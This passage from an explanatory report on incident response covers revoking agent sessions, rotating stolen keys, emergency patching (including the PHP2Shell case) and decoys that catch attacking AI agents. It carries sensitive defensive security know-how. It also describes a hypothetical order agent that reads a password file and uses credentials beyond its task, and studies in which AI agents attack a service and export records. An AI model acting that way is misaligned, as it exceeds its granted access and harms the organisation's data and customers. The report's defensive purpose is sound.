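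Like a shared address, a role (a set of permissions) can be used by several users or agents at once. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that revoking a role's sessions cuts off everyone currently using it, and that they may lose unsaved work. If the retailer runs ten copies of the order agent under one role, revoking the role's sessions because of a problem with one copy would stop all ten.

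AWS also lets administrators deny access to a single session, but the session name can change when one role assumes another. The source identity stays the same, so it is a better value to block on if someone set it when the first session began.

Revoking agents that serve several others requires similar care. If the order agent and the accounts agent use the same translation agent, revoking the order agent and everything it has called would also interrupt accounts. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking the particular grant of authority from one agent to another, so that the translation agent keeps working as long as it has another valid grant. Zhu and Wang add that any job the translation agent is doing for the order agent must stop or get fresh authority from a source that is still valid.

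### Why to save evidence first

Killing a process erases its working memory, which may hold decrypted keys, a list of open connections and scripts that the attacker never saved to disk. If the process runs an AI agent, its memory may also hold the only complete copy of the text the model had read. Without that text, the retailer's engineers may never learn why the order agent opened the password file or what they need to fix.

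A defender agent can usually protect both the data and the evidence if it first blocks outgoing traffic and revokes the session, then copies the process's memory, and only then kills the process. If the process is erasing files on its own machine, blocking traffic won't stop it, so the agent should first freeze the process and its children, which stops the damage and keeps their memory intact.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining suspect saved memories, and recording what the agent derived from them, before deleting anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates "suspended" from "retired" agent identities, so that a team can withdraw access without deleting the audit records. Logs should already be somewhere the agent can't reach. *SoK* (2026) recommends keeping them on another machine, in a form that allows new entries but no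 changes to old ones.

### Automatic attack disruption at Microsoft

Microsoft's Defender security products already include a feature, automatic attack disruption, that contains accounts and devices automatically. According to Microsoft's documentation, it combines signals from devices, logins, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and then restricts them while the attack is still going on. Its detectors include decision trees, neural networks and small language models, so it is closer to a set of specialised detectors with tested responses than to one general model that analyses logs and selects a response.

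The feature can disable an account in the company's user directory, or "contain" it, which leaves the account active but blocks suspicious use of it on protected devices. It can also block communication with a suspicious device. A capability still in preview can isolate a compromised device from most of the network for a limited time, while keeping the connections that investigators need. Because the device keeps running, its memory remains available as evidence.

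Microsoft reports that the detectors behind these actions have at least 99% precision in production data. Precision is the right measure for an automatic response because it accounts for how rare attacks are. At exactly 99%, 1,000 containments would include about ten mistakes. However, the figure relies on Microsoft's own classification of its alarms and doesn't show how many attacks the system misses. Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, where they can't act, and then releases them gradually.

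Security teams can exclude particular accounts, devices and addresses in advance, although Microsoft advises against it because an excluded asset gets no automatic protection. They can also reverse any action, but Microsoft warns that releasing an account or device too early may let the attacker resume. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables a disabled user, Teams and SharePoint typically take another 15 minutes to recognise the account, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. An employee whose account was disabled by mistake could therefore be without email for more than half an hour after an analyst corrects the error.

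## How are stolen keys replaced without breaking the services that use them?

When the furniture retailer's defender agent made the customer database reject the stolen password, neither the thief nor any program that used that password could log in with it. Those programs might include the website's checkout and the warehouse's packing system.

Emergency revocation cancels the stolen credential before a replacement is in place, so services that depend on it stop working. Key rotation issues a new credential, moves the services over and only then revokes the old one. Both credentials work during the move, so no service has to stop. This overlap is harmless in a routine rotation, but after a theft it lets the thief keep using the old credential.

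GitHub, the code-hosting site, gives some business users a button that deletes all their keys and tokens. GitHub's *Revoking your credentials* warns that "automations will break" and that nobody can restore the deleted credentials. Many teams seem to fear an outage more than the leak. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found that 64% of the credentials that were valid when it detected them in 2022 still worked four years later. The company attributes this to fear of outages, though some owners may have forgotten the credentials existed.

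### Forty services and one password

Suppose 40 of the retailer's services share the stolen password, and a script takes two minutes to update each one in turn. If the defender agent revokes the password before the script starts, up to 40 services fail. The first comes back after two minutes and the last after 80, so the average outage is 41 minutes.

Some services may keep working for a while after a password change, because databases usually check a password only when a connection opens. The thief's connection can stay open for the same reason, so the defender agent has to close it separately.

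If the retailer keeps both passwords valid during the update, no service stops, but the stolen one keeps working for up to 80 minutes. At the earlier theft's pace of 1,500 records a minute, an attacker could take 120,000 records in that time.

| Method | Services interrupted | How long the stolen credential works |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the shared password at once | Up to 40, for 41 minutes on average | Moments |
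| Overlap, one service at a time | None | Up to 80 minutes |
| Overlap, ten services at a time | None | Up to 8 minutes |
| Separate passwords, revoke one at once | 1, for 2 minutes | Moments |
| Credentials that last ten minutes | 1, the service that the defender agent blocks | Up to 10 minutes |

If the thief is already exporting records, the retailer should revoke the password and accept the outage. It can update the checkout before its other services so that customers can pay again after two minutes. If an engineer finds the password in a public file and the logs show no sign of misuse, a short overlap during which both the old and new passwords work may be better.

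The options in the last two rows avoid most of this dilemma, but the retailer has to set them up before the theft. If each service has its own password, revoking the order agent's password affects only the order agent, which the defender agent has already logged out. Separate passwords don't help if the intruder has read all 40 from the same password store.

Short-lived credentials usually come from a token broker, a program that checks which service is requesting a credential before issuing it. Services collect new credentials automatically. If the defender agent tells the broker to refuse the order agent, the other 39 services keep working. The main drawback is that if the broker fails, all 40 services stop within ten minutes.

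### The steps of a rotation

AWS describes routine rotation of its access keys in a few steps: create a new key, update all code and configuration files, make sure nothing still uses the old key, and deactivate it. Replacing a stolen key takes more work. The defender agent has to find every copy and user of the key, trace any access the thief obtained with it, issue, deploy and test a replacement, then revoke the old key and watch for attempts to use it.

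Copies of a key tend to spread into configuration files, scripts, build systems and engineers' laptops. A search of the company's files finds many of them, but misses any copy held by an outside supplier. If the key opens a database, the database's login records show who has used it, but the last two months of records may not include a script that produces a quarterly report. The defender agent therefore needs both sources. AWS helps by recording when each of its keys was last used.

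Tracing matters because a thief can use one credential to get others. According to AWS, temporary credentials obtained with one of its long-term keys last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, and revoking the key doesn't necessarily end them. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes intruders who used a key to open a separate login session, which kept working after the victim deactivated the key. CrowdStrike recommends attaching a rule that denies every action to the compromised user. The defender agent should also look for new accounts, new keys and changed permissions.

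The replacement key should have only the permissions that the service needs, which may be fewer than the old key had. The language model directing the rotation doesn't need access to the key. It can have a password store create the key and send it to the service, which keeps the key out of the model's logs.

Testing is easy to get wrong, because a service may look healthy while still using the old key. In March 2025, a routine key rotation caused an outage at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Jones explains in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* that engineers created a new key for the company's file-storage service, sent it to a development version by mistake, and then deleted the old key. For 67 minutes, every attempt to store a file failed, as did about 35% of attempts to read one. While looking for the cause, the engineers issued another key and sent it to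 the wrong version again.

Cloudflare's engineers now have to confirm from the storage system's logs that the service is using the new key before they delete the old one. The logs are better evidence than the service's error rate, because the deletion took about an hour to have any visible effect. If the old key had been stolen, the thief might have been able to keep using it for that hour.

AWS advises engineers to deactivate an old key before deleting it, so they can quickly reactivate it if something breaks. But after a theft, reactivating the key also lets the thief back in. Unless the broken service is vital, the retailer would do better to leave it down for two minutes and give it the new key.

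Attempts to use the old key after it is disabled can reveal the thief or a service that the search missed, and the source address will often show which. AWS notes that its command-line tool stores temporary credentials until they expire, so an employee may also keep using revoked ones without knowing it.

### Why the machine comes before the key

A service must be able to read its own key, which means almost anyone who controls its machine can read the key too. If the defender agent sends a new password to a server where the attacker's program is still running, the attacker will soon have it too. Even without an intruder, the order agent could find the replacement in the same configuration file. The defender agent therefore has to cut off the compromised machine or agent before delivering a new key.

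Even if the machine is clean, an attacker can steal the new keys with another valid credential that gives access to them. This may have happened to Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for vulnerabilities. In late February 2026, attackers took a powerful access token from Trivy's automated build system. The team replaced its credentials over a few days instead of all at once. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) says the attacker could have used a token that was still valid to copy the new secrets as they arrived. Nobody has confirmed that the attacker kept access this way, but on 19 March someone used compromised credentials to publish a version of Trivy that stole its users' passwords and keys.

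The Trivy team's rotation appears to have caused an outage without removing the attacker. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) found that at least 33 automated workflows used the stolen token. One scheduled job failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March and then recovered, which is consistent with the new token reaching it late.

Aqua Security acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the first rotation "was not fully comprehensive". The company removed the malicious files on 19 March, but the attacker returned on 22 March and published two more malicious versions. If an attacker can use one stolen credential to read the replacements for others, it is safer to revoke them all before issuing any new ones, even though more services will stop.

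Attackers can also prepare for revocation. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) analyses malware that spread in August through more than 440 packages of shared JavaScript code. On each infected machine, the malware checked every minute whether the GitHub token it had stolen still worked. If the token stopped working, the malware ran a command that the attacker could change at any time. Defenders couldn't know in advance whether the command would erase the machine's files or do nothing.

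Marinho recommends isolating the machine from the network first, then saving evidence, removing the malware and only then replacing credentials. Isolation doesn't set off the trap, because the malware gets no reply from GitHub at all. Machines where the malware ran should be rebuilt from scratch, since a list of known malicious files may be incomplete.

While the team waits, the attacker can keep using copies of the token from elsewhere. Revoking the token as soon as every infected machine is offline would shorten that period but also set off the malware on any machine the team had missed. Marinho regards this case as an exception and says that revoking first was right in almost every earlier incident of this type. A defender agent could revoke first by default and switch to the slower order when it finds a program monitoring the token.

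### Rotations that missed a credential

Cloudflare had a more serious problem with credentials in 2023. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas trace it to a break-in that October at Okta, which provides login services to other companies. The intruder obtained Cloudflare credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all, but out of thousands it left out one access token and the credentials of three service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people. Staff believed that nothing used these four.

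On 14 November, 27 days after the Okta break-in, an attacker began testing the stolen credentials, which gave access to Cloudflare's internal wiki, its bug database and eventually its source code. The attacker also created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare disabled the stolen service account. After an automatic alert on 23 November, the security team disabled the service account within 35 minutes and found the fake employee account 48 minutes later. The attacker had also installed remote-access software, and the last known activity was on the morning of 24 November.

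Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials as part of a clean-up that occupied much of its technical staff until 5 January. It could have avoided the original mistake even without a perfect inventory. It believed the four credentials were unused, which was a good reason to revoke them first, because revoking unused credentials breaks nothing.

Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a similar omission at the company, which makes monitoring software. On 11 May, malicious code ran on Grafana's build machines and leaked credentials. The company replaced the credentials it believed the attack had exposed, but missed one. By the morning of 14 May, an attacker was using it. The attacker copied all of the company's code and demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

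Grafana confirmed the break-in at 17:39 on 16 May. By 19:33, just under two hours later, it had suspended or replaced all the credentials it knew were affected. The attacker had by then been active for about 60 hours. Grafana didn't finish dealing with the last credential the attacker might have reached until 23:23 the next day, almost 30 hours after confirming the break-in. Most of that time went on credentials that Grafana hadn't yet listed when the response began, so a faster script for replacing known keys would have saved little of it.

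The disruption lasted much longer. Grafana froze non-critical code changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze on 26 May. Each code repository had to pass a review and switch to a token broker that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

These times come from one company and are a poor guide to how long another would need. SANS, which sells security training, suggests that teams ask how long it would take to replace every credential and when they last did so "for real rather than on paper". Replacing credentials often gives them that practice. Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its outside services every week after a later break-in at Drift, a supplier connected to Cloudflare's customer records. Weekly replacement wouldn't stop a three-hour intrusion, but it would have made the October 2023 credentials useless by mid-November.

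### Keys that leak in public

Key rotation is hard to automate fully because a defender agent has to judge whether a key has been stolen and which services depend on it. When a key appears on a public website, the agent can mostly skip the first judgment. Anyone could have copied the key, so its owner should treat it as stolen even if no attack is visible.

Scanners can also recognise some keys with few false positives. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* advises companies that issue keys to start each one with a distinctive prefix and include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest. A random string of the right length is unlikely to have both the prefix and a valid checksum.

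GitHub automatically revokes a valid GitHub token that someone posts in a public code repository, according to its *Token expiration and revocation*. It also accepts reports of tokens found elsewhere. GitHub's *Credential revocation API to revoke exposed PATs is now generally available* (2025) describes a service that lets anyone submit up to 1,000 tokens in one request without logging in. GitHub revokes the valid ones and emails their owners.

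If a defender agent found a file of stolen GitHub tokens on an attacker's server, it could revoke them within minutes without knowing whose they were. But nobody can restore a revoked token, so a program that depends on one will stay broken until the token's owner reads the notification email and creates a new one.

GitHub can't revoke other companies' keys, so it alerts the issuer. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, the issuer then decides whether to revoke the key, issue a new one or contact the customer. Buildkite, which runs automated software builds, revokes tokens found in public repositories at once and then notifies the customer, which gives a thief less time to use them. Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, notifies customers and leaves the revocation to them, so they can move their services to a new key first.

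When a user's key leaks, Amazon Web Services (AWS) can attach a quarantine policy to that user, which blocks nearly 100 kinds of action but leaves the key valid. The user can no longer start new servers, create accounts, change permissions or run AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The policy also blocks requests for certain kinds of temporary credentials, which makes it harder for a thief to turn the key into a longer-lasting session. Servers that are already running keep running.

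AWS designed the policy mainly to prevent fraudulent charges, and aims not to affect customers' existing resources. But the policy blocks reading files from Amazon's S3 storage, so a service that uses the leaked key to do that will fail. It also doesn't block reads from DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, so a thief whose key could read customer records there before the quarantine could still read them afterwards. The owner still has to find the services that use the key, move them to a new key and revoke the old one.

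## Can software be patched while it is under attack?

Ending a session and replacing a password won't keep out an attacker who got in through a software flaw for long. Suppose the furniture retailer's returns page lets customers upload photos of damaged goods, and the image library that resizes the photos has a flaw. Anyone who uploads a certain kind of malformed photo can run commands on the web server. The defender agent can block the attacker's address, but the attacker can upload another photo from a different one.

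### Three ways to close a hole

The retailer can switch off photo uploads, filter them, or correct the library's code.

| Fix | Rough time | What it stops | What customers lose | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the feature | Minutes | Every attack through that feature | The whole feature | Switch it back on |
| Virtual patch | Minutes to hours | Attacks that match the filter | Harmless requests that also match | Delete the filter |
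| Source patch | Hours to months | Every attack on the flaw, if the patch is right | Nothing, if the patch is right | Reinstall the old version, which also restores the flaw |

A virtual patch is a filter or setting that blocks exploitation of a flaw without changing the flawed code. If all the malicious photos claim to be more than 20,000 pixels wide, a filter in front of the website can reject such photos before the library opens them. The filter still lets ordinary photos through, but it misses attacks that trigger the flaw in some other way. Switching off uploads on the returns page stops both kinds of attack there, but attackers can still reach the same library through the photos customers post in product reviews, so only a change to the library protects every route.

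A defender agent can switch off uploads at once, restore them behind a filter when it understands the attack, and remove the filter after the source patch is in place. If an organisation can't patch immediately, CISA advises it to consider taking the system out of service or adding other protections. The retailer might also route suspicious visitors to a copy of the website.

### How automated repair works

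Most of the software a retailer runs comes from outside suppliers, so a source patch usually means installing the supplier's update. An agent has to write a patch itself only if the supplier has none or the flaw is in the retailer's own code.

The agent first reproduces the fault by sending the malicious photo to an isolated copy of the website and confirming that the library crashes. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether a patch had worked. Then it looks for the cause, which may be elsewhere in the code. For example, the library might crash while writing pixels because a different function miscalculated the size of the image much earlier. The agent changes the code, rebuilds the program, replays the attack and runs the project's existing tests. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) replayed each attack ten times in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, because some flaws show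 up only when events happen in a particular order.

If the patch passes, the agent installs it on a few machines and restarts the service there, because a running program keeps using the old code in its memory. Say the retailer has 20 web servers and the agent patches two. It compares their error rates and completed orders with those of the other 18, then either patches the rest or rolls back the two. The filter should stay on during this trial, because the 18 servers still have the flaw and a rollback would restore it on the other two.

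Watching a patch for a short time reveals only common faults. If the patch breaks one request in 10,000 and the two servers handle 3,000 requests in half an hour, the chance of seeing at least one failure in that time is about 26%. A full day of watching would almost certainly reveal the fault if it produces a visible error, but a patch that silently drops a customer's discount could go unnoticed for weeks. Urgent fixes have themselves caused outages, so a good virtual patch is valuable partly because it gives the team time to watch.

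### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

*PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if the program compiles, the attack no longer works and the program still passes its tests. Such a patch may only suppress the symptom, for example by deleting an important function. It may also break something that the tests don't cover. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) notes that a security patch can introduce a new vulnerability.

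Le and colleagues give an example from PHP, the programming language behind most websites. PHP's range() function lists the numbers between two limits. It crashed when one limit was a number and the other an empty list, because it treated the empty list as text. One possible patch makes the function reject any pair treated as text unless both limits really are text. This stops the crash and passes all of PHP's older tests. But PHP also lets programmers pair a number with a number written as text, such as 9.9 and "0", and the patch would break every website that does so. PHP's developers wrote a narrower fix and added a test for the mixed case.

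To measure how often this happens, the researchers collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. They had AI agents write patches without seeing the tests that the projects' developers had added with the official fixes, then ran those tests on the patched code.

| Model | Stopped the attack | Passed the older tests | Passed the developers' new tests | Share of attack-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
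|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Of the 101 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the attack, 33 failed the developers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the older tests, so those did little to reveal the failures. Not all 33 left a security hole, because a patch also fails if it blocks legitimate input, as in the range() example. Opus 4.7 is no longer the newest model, but the agents received a written description of each bug, which a defender agent facing an unknown flaw wouldn't have.

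A captured attack may be only a limited help to an agent writing a patch. For bugs in the language Go, giving Sonnet 4.0 a short, readable program that triggered the flaw raised the share of patches that stopped the attack from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%. For bugs in C and C++, the attack was usually an unreadable file, and providing it changed neither figure. Attacks that a defender agent captures live will often look more like that file.

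Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the known attack but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. That seems too strict for an emergency. A patch that blocks only the attack in progress does the same job as a virtual patch, and the retailer could use it for a night if everyone treats it as temporary.

Other studies report lower success rates, but their failures include patches that ordinary testing would catch. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) examined 319 AI-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. Only 24.8% were fully correct, and 51.4% failed both the security and the functional tests. The success rate ranged from 45% for infinite loops to zero for missing checks on input. A virtual patch adds a check on input, so it may be most useful for the flaws that automated repair fixed least often.

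Applications built on language models, like the retailer's order agent, have flaws of their own. One chatbot's web page, for instance, displayed the model's output without removing harmful code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that, on average, 72.3% of the patches agents wrote for such flaws passed the security tests or the functional tests, but not both.

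A person can often tell whether a patch fixes the cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports that this takes 16 minutes per patch, which it considers too much work for every patch in a large study. But a retailer with a working filter and one patch to check can spare 16 minutes, if it has someone who understands the code.

### From the AI Cyber Challenge to 2026

Before language models, automated repair tools rarely fixed security flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an evaluation in which the best tools produced a testable patch for about 20% of real flaws. About 44% of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking anything else, so the tools repaired about 9% of the flaws overall.

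DARPA, the US military's research agency, then ran a two-year competition for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software with 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

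DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per task, but a task could be either a bug report or a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws. The seven teams duplicated much of each other's work on the same code, so a single system would probably cost less.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11, all in Java programs. They produced none for the six flaws in C programs, though much of the software that runs servers is written in C. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects while competing for bonus prizes, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

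In the competition, the systems worked on copies of software that no customers were using. There is still no well-documented public case of an AI system writing a source patch and installing it on a live service to stop an attack in progress. An agent that can change a live shop's code needs firm limits on its authority and behaviour that is easy to audit. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, concludes that researchers have built agents that can act but have not yet achieved either of these safeguards.

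### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, the public learned of two critical flaws in PHP, known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. AI had helped reveal how serious they were.

A developer noticed signs of the main flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). If a request used up PHP's memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The security team developed several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash them or forcing changes to many add-ons. At the time, nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the team put off choosing a fix for months.

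On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to do it. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The fix then became the Foundation's top priority but still took ten weeks. The security team used AI to validate reports and group duplicates, while "a person makes every call and works on every patch". A system that could write a patch in 45 minutes would have saved little time on the hardest part, deciding what the fix could be allowed to break.

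AI also added to the team's work. Since July, the team had published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before reaching a verdict.

The developers planned to publish the details and the fix together on 22 October, so that attackers would get no head start. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how screenshots of an attack tool spread and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif had also published a video of its attack by mistake, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs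 first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The PHP team brought the release forward to 21 October.

The software distributor Chainguard gave its customers the fix a few hours before the public release. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while everyone else was waiting for it. An attacker can often find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up.

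Website owners had few good options while they waited, and hundreds of sites went offline. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects advice from that day, including two unofficial stopgaps. One was to switch off a setting that tracks upload progress. The other was a filter that rejected any request in the format browsers use to upload files, which would also disable the retailer's returns photos. When someone suggested that the setting might be enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that the only real protection was to update PHP. *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Barnes, 2026) reports the team's official advice that no workaround gave complete protection. In one common server setup, an attack could succeed before any of the website's own code ran, so a filter built into the website would have acted too late.

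Attackers tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws before the fix came out. According to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, and mass activity began shortly after the fix was released. In *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the security firm OffSeq, which runs decoy servers that record attacks, dates the first suspicious request to about 16 hours before the fix.

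Very few of these attempts are known to have worked. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts against the company's monitoring servers between 21 and 28 October. Only two succeeded, both on 28 October, nearly a week after the fix. Outside those servers, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of known victims can't settle this, because it may partly reflect how many owners patched quickly or took their sites offline. But it suggests that owners who installed the update within a day or two usually did so before attackers got in.

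Many operators couldn't patch right away. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had been installed. A defender agent could do this work without writing any code. It could list the machines that run PHP, fetch the right package for each and check which version every running process has loaded.

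Old software is harder to patch. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive official updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. A filter or a shutdown may be the only protection for these systems.

The official fix was also incomplete. Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reports that the PHP Foundation disclosed a third, related flaw on 26 October but left it for a routine release because an attack would need an unlikely combination of settings. On 19 November, Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, listed an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell among the problems PHP had just corrected. People who knew the code well had spent ten weeks on the original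 fix, so incorrect patches do not come only from AI. Keeping the filter for a few weeks after patching gives a team some protection against such mistakes.

### Why a patch doesn't remove an intruder

A patch fixes a vulnerability, but as Laracraft's *PHP2Shell* points out, it doesn't show whether someone has already exploited that vulnerability. Suppose an attacker exploits the retailer's image library at 2:00, and the defender agent installs a patch and restarts the web server at 6:00. The restart ends any malicious code running inside the web server's process, but it may not end a separate program that the attacker launched from that process.

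The attacker may also have saved a file in the website's folder that runs commands whenever someone requests it. The patched server will still run that file, because running it doesn't depend on the flaw. Scheduled jobs and extra user accounts would survive the restart too, and the attacker could still use any password copied from the server.

The defender agent should copy the server's memory before the restart, as it should before killing a process. If it finds signs of a break-in, it is safer to build a new server from a clean copy with the patched software before replacing any passwords. The agent also has to search logs from well before the patch. For PHP2Shell, even a company that updated within minutes of the release has to search back at least to Amazon's sighting on 17 October.

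## Do decoys catch attacks run by AI agents?

An intruder who got in before the patch may be hard to find among weeks of ordinary log entries. Defenders can make the search easier by planting decoys that only an intruder has a reason to touch. In tests, decoys have reliably caught AI agents that had to explore an unfamiliar system. They have done much worse where a real weakness was easy to see, and they have also caught a legitimate agent.

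### How a decoy raises an alarm

The furniture retailer could plant two kinds of decoy. A decoy endpoint is a fake address or service that legitimate users have no reason to contact, such as an old-looking administration page that nothing on the website links to. A canary credential, or honeytoken, is a planted password or key whose use raises an alarm. For cloud services, it is usually a working key that has no permissions. When someone tries the key, the provider logs the attempt and the caller's address. If the retailer puts a different key in each place, the log also shows where the thief found it.

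Decoys are much older than language models. According to *SoK*, a review of decoy computers (honeypots), defenders have used them since at least the 1980s. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces honeytokens, which are fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials, to Lance Spitzner. Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest later added honeywords, false passwords stored alongside the real ones. A thief who cracks a stolen password file can't tell which passwords are real, and logging in with a false one sets off an alarm.

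Decoys are useful to a defender agent because they have a low false-positive rate. In the earlier example, a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 calls a day. If decoys caught only two of the ten malicious calls, but only one in ten million legitimate calls touched a decoy, the company would get two true alarms a day and one false alarm every ten days. About 95% of its alarms would then be real. This result depends on legitimate users leaving decoys alone.

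Canary credentials do catch thieves in practice. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six machines that took 53 canary keys from a group of honeypots over six days. The thief tried the keys on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. In the last case, the attempt came from a machine that had never contacted the honeypots, so blocking the address that took the key wouldn't have stopped the thief from using it. But this thief was running a script that took whatever it found, whereas an AI agent can choose which leads to follow.

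### When the real key is easier to find

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports four small studies of what AI agents do in this situation. Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, built a mock service that held invented records and exported them to anyone with the right key. Its one deliberate weakness was a debugging page, meant for programmers, that displayed the key.

In the first study, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside that page, including a backup file with a canary key and an outdated internal service. In one version, the service also produced endless pages of results to keep an attacker busy. The attacking agent ran on a model with 9.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. The agent ignored every decoy in both versions, read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records in six requests, which took about a minute.

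The study ran only one session per version, so it can't show how often decoys fail. The same agent failed even in the one session without decoys, because it kept sending its export request to the wrong address. But the two successful sessions show that an agent with a working key doesn't need to explore.

For the second study, Ghifiardi moved the bait to where the leak had been. An even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions.

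| Defence | What the debugging page returned | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with the attacker's access revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening | An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening and a decoy | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The sessions ran in matched sets, so Ghifiardi could compare them pair by pair. In all 20 pairs, the undefended service lost its records and the service with the decoy kept them. If the defences made no difference, the chance that 20 differing pairs would all differ in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. No pair differed between hardening alone and hardening with a decoy.

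All of the prevention therefore came from closing the leak. The decoy identified the attacker and cut off its access for 15 minutes. In the one session without a revocation, the agent read the canary key but then tried a different, invalid key.

With only 20 sessions, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The agent also knew from its instructions where to look. More importantly, the service had only one weakness, so the study couldn't measure how often revocation stops an attacker who would otherwise find a second way in. That may be revocation's main preventive benefit.

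At the retailer, the order agent found the database password in a configuration file. If engineers had replaced that password with a canary, the agent's first login would have failed and raised an alarm before any records left. Deleting the password would have protected the records equally well, but nobody would have learned that the order agent was trying passwords it found.

### From an alarm to a revocation

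Ghifiardi's third study measured how quickly a decoy's alarm could cut off an attacker's access. It ran on Google Cloud with OpenCanary, a free honeypot program, and used scripted clients instead of AI agents. Ghifiardi gave the attacking client a valid key so that only the alarm could stop it. When the client logged in to the decoy, OpenCanary alerted a gateway, which revoked that client's access. The first refused export came no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate client then made 100 requests, all of which succeeded.

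An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds. Both figures are single measurements on a quiet test system, and a busy one might be slower. But at the 1,500 commands an hour that CrowdStrike recorded for ARTEX, an attacker sends one every 2.4 seconds on average, so a revocation this fast could take effect before the next command.

Attackers could also abuse an automatic response by forging an alert to lock out a legitimate client. Ghifiardi's gateway therefore accepts alerts only from the honeypot's verified address, and its internal control messages must carry a valid signature and be less than 30 seconds old. The gateway rejected the forged and replayed alerts in the test.

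### A legitimate agent that took the bait

In the fourth study, Ghifiardi put several attacking agents and one legitimate agent on the service together, once using scripts and three times using language models.

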